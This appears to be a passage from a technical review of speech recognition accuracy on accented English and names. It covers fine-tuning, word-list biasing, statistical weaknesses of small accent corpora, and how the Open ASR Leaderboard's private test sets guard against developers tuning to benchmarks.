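Accent can't be the main reason Whisper large v3 does badly on names, because its WER was 73.1% on names and 18.1% on numbers from the same collection, though the mix of speakers may differ. The recordings of names average about 2.5 seconds, so they offer little context, and one misspelled name can be a large share of the words. Intron's Sahara V2 had a WER of 12.4% on names, but Intron also built the benchmark and supplied the recordings, so Sahara's training data may include many of the same names.

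Accuracy also varied between countries, although the country figures cover many kinds of speech as well as names. Averaged over the systems, WER was 31.0% for Nigeria, 29.7% for South Africa, 24.4% for Kenya and 21.3% for Uganda. The gap between countries was wider for some systems. One version of NVIDIA's Parakeet had a WER of 32.6% for Nigeria and 9.4% for Uganda. Some of this spread probably comes from the recordings, because the test data includes noisy parliamentary debates from Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa and Kenya, but none from Uganda.

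### One LoRA per region

Language-learning apps need to get names right, because learners talk about their favourite singers and home towns. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, worked on this problem at Stimuler, which makes such an app. They measured entity recall, the share of names in the reference transcript that the recogniser reproduces exactly apart from capitalisation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a three-billion-parameter speech language model, by training a separate LoRA on 9,000 recordings for each of three groups of learners, from India, Indonesia and Latin America.

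They made two versions of each LoRA. One used randomly chosen recordings, and the other used recordings that a simple filter had picked as likely to contain names, mainly by looking for acronyms, titles such as "Dr" and capital letters in mid-sentence. The filtered recordings were about 2.8 times as likely to contain a name as the random ones. The table shows entity recall, with WER in brackets.

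| Learners from | Whisper | Qwen, not fine-tuned | LoRA, random recordings | LoRA, name-rich recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 78.6% (9.6%) | 65.3% (11.0%) | 74.4% (6.5%) | 79.5% (6.0%) |
| Indonesia | 79.2% (12.7%) | 70.8% (13.2%) | 81.7% (7.7%) | 84.6% (7.4%) |
| Latin America | 76.9% (16.4%) | 68.8% (16.8%) | 79.1% (10.8%) | 81.9% (10.0%) |

The headline result, a rise in entity recall from 53–55% to 80–85%, compares the LoRAs with a much smaller Parakeet model that the company used before. Compared with the same Qwen model before fine-tuning, recall rose by 13 to 14 points. Choosing name-rich recordings accounted for 2.8 to 4.2 points of this in the researchers' statistical test. (The table implies 5.1 points for India.)

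Ordinary accent adaptation helped with names, but less than with words overall. The LoRAs trained on random recordings cut WER by 36% to 42% in relative terms and the share of missed names by 26% to 37%. For Indian learners, this version had a much lower WER than Whisper but missed more names.

The gains are uncertain for two reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI system, wrote the reference transcripts for both training and testing, so a fine-tuned model could score better by learning Gemini's spellings and its tendency to keep every "um". The test recordings were all new, but the same names could occur in training and test, and Husain and colleagues don't report separate results for new names.

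### Supplying a list of words

An organisation that knows which names to expect can give the recogniser a list of them at transcription time. A hospital could supply its patients' surnames. Engineers call this contextual biasing, because the list makes the recogniser more likely to output those words. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs no training for each new list.

Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, describe a version for Whisper that adds each listed word to the decoder's vocabulary. A text encoder turns list entry l into a vector z_l. At each step, the decoder scores the entry as

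s_l = (M o) · (N z_l) / √d

where o is the decoder's current output vector, M and N are trained matrices, and d is the vectors' length. The decoder then computes probabilities over the ordinary word pieces and the list entries together. "Ifeadigo" becomes one choice instead of a sequence of four pieces, so it can compete with "Diego" on equal terms. Huber and Waibel trained only the added parts, using Common Voice recordings and lists of 200 words, most of them irrelevant to the recording.

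They compared this version with three speech language models, which took the list as part of a text prompt. The table gives the WER on the listed words only, for company earnings calls and YouTube videos. When a recording came with a list, the list contained the rare words from that recording, either alone or with 250 irrelevant words.

| System | Calls, no list | Calls, right words | Calls, 250 extra | YouTube, no list | YouTube, right words | YouTube, 250 extra |
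|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with added vocabulary | 18.7% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

A short, accurate word list removed about half of Whisper's errors on the listed words in earnings calls and 88% in YouTube videos. The speech language models lost much of their gain when the lists were long, and they did better on words near the start of the prompt.

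A list can also do harm, because the recogniser may output listed words that nobody said. According to *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), engineers have known about this fault since the early days of the technique and have designed systems to limit it. In Huber and Waibel's tests on earnings calls, a list of 250 irrelevant words raised Whisper's overall WER from 13.5% to 16.0%. An alternative design, which uses at most one list entry at each step, raised it only to 14.3%. But when the list held only the right words, this design's error rate on the YouTube names was 16.9%, against 5.7% for the first design.

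None of these tests looked at accents in particular. The closest result for accented speech is in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, for which Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to record sentences such as "I'm on Cesar Chavez", using 29 San Francisco street names. Fifteen recognisers got the street wrong 44% of the time on average. Accuracy was 64% for people who gave English as their only primary language and 46% for those with other primary languages. Whisper large had a WER of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong.

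Telling the models in a prompt that the speaker would give an address barely helped. When Zhou and colleagues put all 29 possible street names in the prompt, average accuracy was still only 76%. The errors may come from poor recognition of the sounds, confusion between similar names or poor use of the list. Zhou and colleagues do not break this result down by the speaker's language, and they used ordinary prompts, not a component trained to use lists.

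Fine-tuning on the names themselves worked better. Zhou and colleagues cloned voices from Common Voice recordings in languages such as Spanish, then had a synthesiser speak English street names within Spanish sentences, which gave the names an accent. Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 such clips improved accuracy by nearly 60% in relative terms for speakers whose primary language is not English. Because the clips contain the kind of name the model has to recognise, the gain combines the effects of learning the accent and learning the vocabulary.

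A list gives the recogniser a word's spelling but not how a particular person will say it. Huber and Waibel (2025) found that Whisper failed to recognise "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, even with the word on its list, writing "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another. In their method, when someone corrects "Lodea" to "Lottia", the program compares later audio with the vector for "Lodea" and outputs "Lottia" when it matches. On 300 recordings chosen because the list had failed, one correction per name lowered WER on the listed words from 82.8% to 30.6%. Replacing the misrecognised names with the corrected ones in the finished transcripts lowered it only to 46.2%. The method could suit accented speakers, whose pronunciation of a name may differ from what the spelling suggests, but Huber and Waibel did not test it on accents.

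### Whether accent fine-tuning reaches new words

Fine-tuning on accented speech probably helps with some words absent from the training text, but less than with words that appear in it. It should help most with names spelled as they sound. A recogniser trained on Nigerian speakers learns which letters usually represent their vowels, and can apply this to "Kaduna" even if the transcripts don't contain it. This won't help with a name that has an irregular spelling or sounds like a much more common word. In Huber and Waibel's work, Whisper transcribed "PIPOW", the name of a framework, as "PayPal", and better adaptation to the speaker's accent might not have prevented the error.

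The evidence for even this partial gain is indirect, because neither *AfriNames* nor *Beyond WER* reports separate results for names absent from training. A direct test would be to fine-tune a recogniser on accented speech as usual, then score test words that occur in the fine-tuning transcripts separately from those that don't. Researchers could do this with existing corpora, provided they kept test sentences out of training.

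## Why results on a few accent corpora can mislead

Much of the evidence on accented English comes from a few small corpora. For example, the unseen-accent results for MAS-LoRA, MoPE-LoRA and contrastive training all come from L2-ARCTIC. How researchers build, split and score such corpora can make a gain look larger or more general than it is.

### Four speakers per accent

L2-ARCTIC has thousands of recordings for every accent but only four speakers, so an accent's WER depends heavily on who they are.

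Suppose the four speakers of one accent have WERs of 8%, 12%, 18% and 30%. The mean is 17%, and the standard deviation s is 9.6 points. The standard error of the mean is

SE = s / √n = 9.6 / √4 = 4.8 points

which is roughly how far the mean would move if the researchers recruited four other people. Now suppose another team tests a new system on four different speakers and gets a mean of 15%. If those speakers vary as much, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 6.8 points, so the 2-point gain tells us almost nothing. With four speakers on each side, a difference would have to reach nearly 17 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

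Most studies test both systems on the same speakers, which allows a paired test. This test uses the change for each speaker, so it doesn't matter that some speakers are harder to transcribe than others. If the new system has WERs of 7%, 10%, 16% and 27% on the original four speakers, the gains are 1, 2, 2 and 3 points. The average is again 2 points, but its standard error is only 0.4. If the gains were 0, 0, 0 and 8 points, the average and its standard error would both be 2, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Similarly, when Phi-4 Multimodal received in-context examples from the Hispanic-English Corpus, one speaker of seven accounted for almost all the improvement.

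Researchers can also estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. A program draws speakers at random from the original group, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average gain. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true gain. With four speakers, only 35 different groups are possible, so the range is crude and usually too narrow.

With four speakers, an exact test of whether two systems differ cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the gain. If the systems were equally good, each speaker's gain would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 16 patterns of gains and losses would be equally likely. The two most extreme patterns, all gains and all losses, would together have a probability of 2/16, or 0.125. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes that gains are normally distributed, which four values are too few to check.

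Pooling all 24 speakers gives a much better test of whether a method helps with these six accents. Testing whether it would help with a seventh requires treating each accent as one observation. With six accents, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, so a method has to improve all six to reach significance at the 0.05 level. MoPE-LoRA did so relative to a single LoRA, but MAS-LoRA was worse for Vietnamese speakers. Even this test slightly overstates the evidence, since the six leave-one-accent-out models share most of their training data.

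Resampling recordings instead of speakers makes results look far more certain than they are. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so n recordings are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of recordings per speaker and ρ is the share of the variation in error that comes from differences between speakers. With 1,000 recordings from each of four speakers and ρ of 0.05, the 4,000 recordings are worth fewer than 80. Recording the same four people for longer would never raise the figure above 80.

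In their comparison of 16 systems, Metzger and colleagues tested significance by resampling the "WER distributions" of each accent 1,000 times, but they did not specify whether they drew speakers or recordings. The choice makes no difference in the Speech Accent Archive, where each person reads one passage, but it could decide whether a result counts as significant in L2-ARCTIC, which has many recordings per speaker.

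### The same sentences in training and testing

Speakers in L2-ARCTIC read many of the same sentences, so the training and test data overlap heavily. In the leave-one-accent-out tests by Thai and colleagues, the training data had about 20,000 recordings of some 1,300 different sentences, and the left-out speakers read about 1,200 sentences. Nearly every test sentence was therefore also in the training data, in an average of about 15 recordings by other speakers.

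A Transformer encoder draws on the whole recording, so it can learn specific sentences as well as sounds. After training on 15 readings of "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", it can use the opening words to fill in the ending, even if a Vietnamese speaker's "engagements" is unclear. That lowers WER on a test that reuses the sentence but won't help when the speaker says something else.

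The results fit this explanation. With ordinary fine-tuning, all four of Thai and colleagues' encoders, including WavLM large, did better on new accents with familiar sentences than on familiar accents with new sentences. The difference was half a percentage point for base wav2vec 2.0 and 10 points for base WavLM (15.5% against 25.4%). The models tested on new sentences also had fewer training recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

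Thai and colleagues argue that the encoders did not simply memorise transcripts during contrastive training, because the training also lowered WER on new sentences. This is partly convincing, but for all four encoders the relative gain without a language model was smaller on new sentences than on new accents.

They chose not to test new accents and new sentences together, saying this would make the results harder to interpret and to compare with earlier work. But a person with an unfamiliar accent will mostly say new sentences, so the combined test is the closest to real use. It would also be feasible, since holding out one accent and a fifth of the sentences leaves two-thirds of the recordings for training. Rotating through six accents and five groups of sentences takes 30 training runs and tests every recording once.

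The Speech Accent Archive is an extreme case because every speaker reads the same 69-word passage. One word that a recogniser always gets wrong, such as "slabs", adds 1.4 points to the WER of every accent, so fixing that word would look like progress on every accent. Fine-tuning on even one of the archive's speakers also trains the model on the whole test script.

### Voices mistaken for accents

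If the same people appear in training and test recordings, a model can do better on the test by learning their voices, as Shibano and colleagues' comparison of known and new speakers suggests.

Keeping speakers apart does not remove the problem for methods that represent each accent by a vector or an expert. A network that has to name the accent of L2-ARCTIC's recordings can succeed by memorising 24 voices. Its "Korean" vector may then describe four particular people, which is little use for a fifth. Sun (2026), in *De-Speakerizing Accented ASR*, calls this speaker entanglement and proposes several ways to measure it:

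- Compare WER when speakers overlap between training and testing with WER when they do not.
- Train a small classifier to identify the speaker from the accent vector. If it succeeds, the vector contains information about the voice.
- Use the vectors to judge whether two recordings come from the same person, and count the mistakes.
- Compare the accent vectors with vectors from networks built to recognise speakers.

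Sun would then use a reversed gradient to remove the speaker's identity from the accent vector, and feed the cleaned vector to a frozen Whisper model. This is a research plan with no results yet. Because a speaker's identity determines the accent label, a vector with no information about the speaker would have none about the accent either. The method would therefore have to remove only the differences between speakers who share an accent, which is hard to learn from four people.

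Sun also plans to test how best to divide recording time among speakers. For 20 hours of speech, Sun would compare 20 speakers recorded for an hour each, 80 for 15 minutes each and 200 for 6 minutes each. Sun expects more speakers to be better when data is scarce, as Yong and colleagues found for unseen accents.

### Accents that may not be unseen

OpenAI has not released Whisper's training audio, which may include many hours of English from Korean or Indian speakers. So when fine-tuning on five accents improves recognition of a sixth, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model learned something general about accents or is drawing on similarly accented speech from its original training.

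A model may also have been trained on the test recordings themselves. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers on the AI platform Hugging Face, has two partial safeguards against this. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that using several test sets makes it easier to spot a model that does suspiciously well on one of them. Each group of tests also includes at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. But a model trained on all the test sets would not stand out on any one, and outsiders cannot check whether a company has respected a licence. Srivastav and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out contamination.

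The best protection is to record the test speech after the model's release. Where that isn't possible, a model with disclosed training data gives more reliable evidence. MoE-CTC, for example, was trained only on audiobooks and recordings of the five seen accents, though some of the volunteers who read the audiobooks may have had one of the nine unseen accents.

### What an accent label covers

Accent labels are often broad. MCV-ACCENT has one label for all of Africa, while the AfriSpeech-200 test set alone covers 108 accents. A single WER for "African English" could hide large differences between accents. MCV-ACCENT also has one label for England, so speakers from Newcastle and London are grouped together.

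The accent labels follow political borders, so some unseen accents are close to ones in the training data. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* reports that the large MoE-CTC model had a WER of 6.3% on Welsh speakers and 17.9% on Singaporean speakers, both unseen accents, compared with 7.8% on Canadian speakers, whose accent was in its training data. An average over the nine unseen accents therefore combines accents that need little adaptation with ones that need a lot.

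Speakers also sometimes mislabel their own accents, as Li Xinyuan and colleagues' check of Common Voice's "US" label suggests. Suppose a fifth of the speakers labelled "US" are L2 speakers with a WER of 20%, and the others have a WER of 8%. The measured WER for the US group is then 10.4%, and its gap to another accent at 20% appears to be 9.6 points instead of 12.

Wrong labels can also put a supposedly unseen accent into the training data. If an Indian speaker chooses "US" on Common Voice, their recordings may be grouped with the seen accents.

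### Averages, text clean-up and baselines

The ranking of two systems can depend on how researchers average the results, for example when a test set covers two accents and one has nine times as many words as the other.

| System | WER, accent with 9,000 words | WER, accent with 1,000 words | Average weighted by words | Average with accents equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 30% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
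| B | 9% | 22% | 10.3% | 15.5% |

A is slightly ahead when every word counts equally, but B is well ahead when every accent counts equally. The word-weighted average better predicts how many errors the system will make if its users resemble the test set. The accent-weighted average is better for judging whether a system works across accents, but it is strongly influenced by accents with little data, whose scores are uncertain.

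WER also depends on whether it is calculated over all the words together or averaged over recordings. If a recogniser gets a one-word answer wrong and makes one error in a 19-word sentence, it has made two errors in 20 words, a WER of 10%. The average of the two recordings' WERs is 53%.

The clean-up rules that researchers apply before scoring can also change WER a lot. The Open ASR Leaderboard's program removes punctuation, capital letters and filler words such as "uh", converts numbers to digits and standardises spelling. Take this sentence:

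- Correct: "I I went to the uh store at six"
- Output: "I went to the store at 6"

Without clean-up, the output has three errors in nine words, a WER of 33%. After clean-up, "six" matches "6" and "uh" is gone, but the missing repeat of "I" still counts as a deletion. That leaves one error in eight words, a WER of 12.5%. People speaking a second language may repeat words more often. If they do, a recogniser that leaves out everyone's repeated words will appear to have a larger accent gap than it really has.

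Percentage gains depend on the baseline, as in the fairness study on EdAcc, and also on the size of the encoder. With a small encoder, MoE-CTC removed 21% of the errors on Indian speakers and 17% of those on Hong Kong speakers. With a large encoder, it removed 9% and 38%, respectively. Two studies that each tested a different size could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which accent benefits more.

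### Reading aloud and talking

Most accent corpora consist of read speech, because it is cheap to record and the script serves as the transcript. But people who read aloud don't choose their own words or grammar, and they rarely restart a sentence. A recogniser can therefore do well on read speech in an accent and badly on the same accent in a meeting.

Metzger and colleagues found that some of the latest systems still had accent gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech. The unscripted figure is uncertain because it comes from few recordings, but a wider gap would be expected there, since conversation adds hesitation, faster speech and less predictable wording.

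When speakers read from a script, their misreadings can also be counted as recognition errors. If a speaker misreads "engagements" as "arrangements", a recogniser that correctly writes "arrangements" is marked wrong, because the reference transcript is the printed sentence. L2 speakers probably misread more often than L1 speakers, so unless someone checks the recordings, the accent gap in a reading test partly measures reading ability.

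### The Open ASR Leaderboard's accent data

Developers often judge a recogniser by its rank on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which covered 86 systems from 26 organisations in March 2026. Its main English ranking averaged WER over eight public test sets. Two of these were the clean and harder parts of LibriSpeech, so audiobook recordings made up a quarter of the score. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* notes that North American and British English dominate the leaderboard's public datasets.

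A good leaderboard score is weak evidence that a system handles less common accents well. Metzger and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen as the leaderboard's top system, with an error rate of about 5%. On the ALLSTAR corpus, its error rate nearly doubled for Cantonese and Nkore speakers, and it did 6.7 and 10.1 points worse on these accents than much older versions of Whisper.

Teams are also tempted to tune their models to popular public tests. Appen (2026), a company that sells speech data, lists three ways to do this in its own announcement: training on the test sets, collecting data that resembles them and optimising for the average score. The first is cheating, but the other two can happen without any intention to deceive, when a team keeps whichever version of its model scores best.

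In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added 11 test sets that developers cannot download (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The sets contain about 30 hours of speech in five accents, supplied by the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI.

| Accent | Number of sets | Read speech (hours) | Conversation (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 5 | 3.9 | 12.1 |
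| British | 2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Indian | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Canadian | 1 | 1.5 | none |
| Australian | 1 | 1.4 | none |

A developer submits a model with its results on the public sets, and the leaderboard's staff check those results and run the private tests. They publish separate averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and non-American accents. Hugging Face withholds the scores for individual sets so that developers cannot raise their average by targeting one accent or one data company.

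Withholding the scores makes tuning harder, but it also prevents users from finding the figure for their own accent. A model with a WER of 6% on the British, Canadian and Australian sets and 18% on the two Indian ones would have a non-American average of 10%, and a buyer in India could not find out about the 18%.

Comparing the American and non-American averages can also mislead. Three of the five American sets are conversations, but only two of the six others are, and conversation is usually harder to recognize. Suppose a model has a WER of 5% on American read speech and 15% on American conversation, and its WER is 3 points higher on every other accent in both styles. Its average would be 11.0% on the American sets and 11.3% on the others, so the 3-point accent gap would appear to be 0.3 points.

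Wei Chu, a researcher commenting below the announcement, objected that both companies also sell speech data to firms that build recognisers, so a customer might train on recordings much like the private tests. Hugging Face agrees that this could happen and has asked both companies not to supply the test recordings to their clients. It also says that using two suppliers reduces the advantage of having bought from one. The leaderboard's default ranking leaves out the private sets, though users can include them to see how the order changes.

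This reply deals with the ranking better than with the tests themselves. A promise not to sell particular recordings doesn't cover similar ones from the same speakers, studios or scripts. Because the per-set scores are secret, outsiders can't check whether Appen's customers do unusually well on Appen's sets. Chu also suggested letting researchers propose open datasets, and Hugging Face replied that they already can.

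Newer additions cover more accents. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes Monsoon, a pair of test collections for Indian English and Hindi. Together they include 4,888 speakers from hundreds of Indian districts, rather than long recordings of a few speakers. The collections have a public and a private part with different speakers, and each segment comes with details such as the speaker's region, age, education and phone. In an example analysis of the Indian English set, models with nearly identical overall scores differed substantially by region, which a single "Indian" label would have hidden.

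Hugging Face, working with the company Liva AI, then added Egyptian and Nigerian English on 6 November 2026 (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). A test added in December shows that models with equal WERs can differ in other ways too. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper large v3 and a version of Parakeet both had a WER of about 10% on workplace recordings, but Whisper got 87% of critical values such as file paths and phone numbers right, compared with 79% for Parakeet.

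### A test that would avoid these faults

A better test would start with more speakers. If the gain from a new method varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting an average gain of 2 points four times out of five takes about

n ≈ 7.8 × 4² / 2² ≈ 32

speakers per accent. Twelve accents would need 384 speakers, and at half an hour each the recordings would come to 192 hours. This is far more work than L2-ARCTIC, but Monsoon already has over ten times as many speakers. Measuring the gap between two accents is harder, because the speakers are different people and the comparison cannot be paired. With the spread in the invented example above, detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 60 speakers for each accent.

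Each speaker would read some sentences that everyone reads and some that nobody else does, then hold an unscripted conversation. The shared sentences would allow comparisons between accents on the same wording. Transcribers would write down what speakers said, including misreadings. Speakers would state where they grew up, their first language and when they learned English, instead of choosing one accent label. Trained listeners would check how closely the accents match those descriptions. All the recordings would be made after the models under test were released.

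In fine-tuning experiments, no speaker or sentence would appear in both training and testing, even for held-out accents. MCV-ACCENT's splits are a good model. The baselines would include ordinary fine-tuning with the same encoder, the same recordings and a similar number of parameters. Another would be fine-tuning on mainstream speakers recorded in the same way, to show how much of the gain comes from the corpus instead of the accent. Researchers would also repeat each training run several times, because results can vary noticeably between runs of the same method.

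Careful evaluators would publish the clean-up program with the results and report word error rate (WER) in percentage points for every accent, alongside both kinds of average. To estimate uncertainty, they would resample accents and then speakers within each accent, keeping each speaker's results from the two systems paired. They would also separately score words that never occur in the training transcripts.

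The organisers would keep half of the test speakers private and get their recordings from people and suppliers that don't sell training data. They could still publish a score for each accent if they limited how often a developer could submit a model, and they could replace some of the private speakers every year. If a model improved on the public speakers but not on the private ones, its developers had probably tuned it to the public test.
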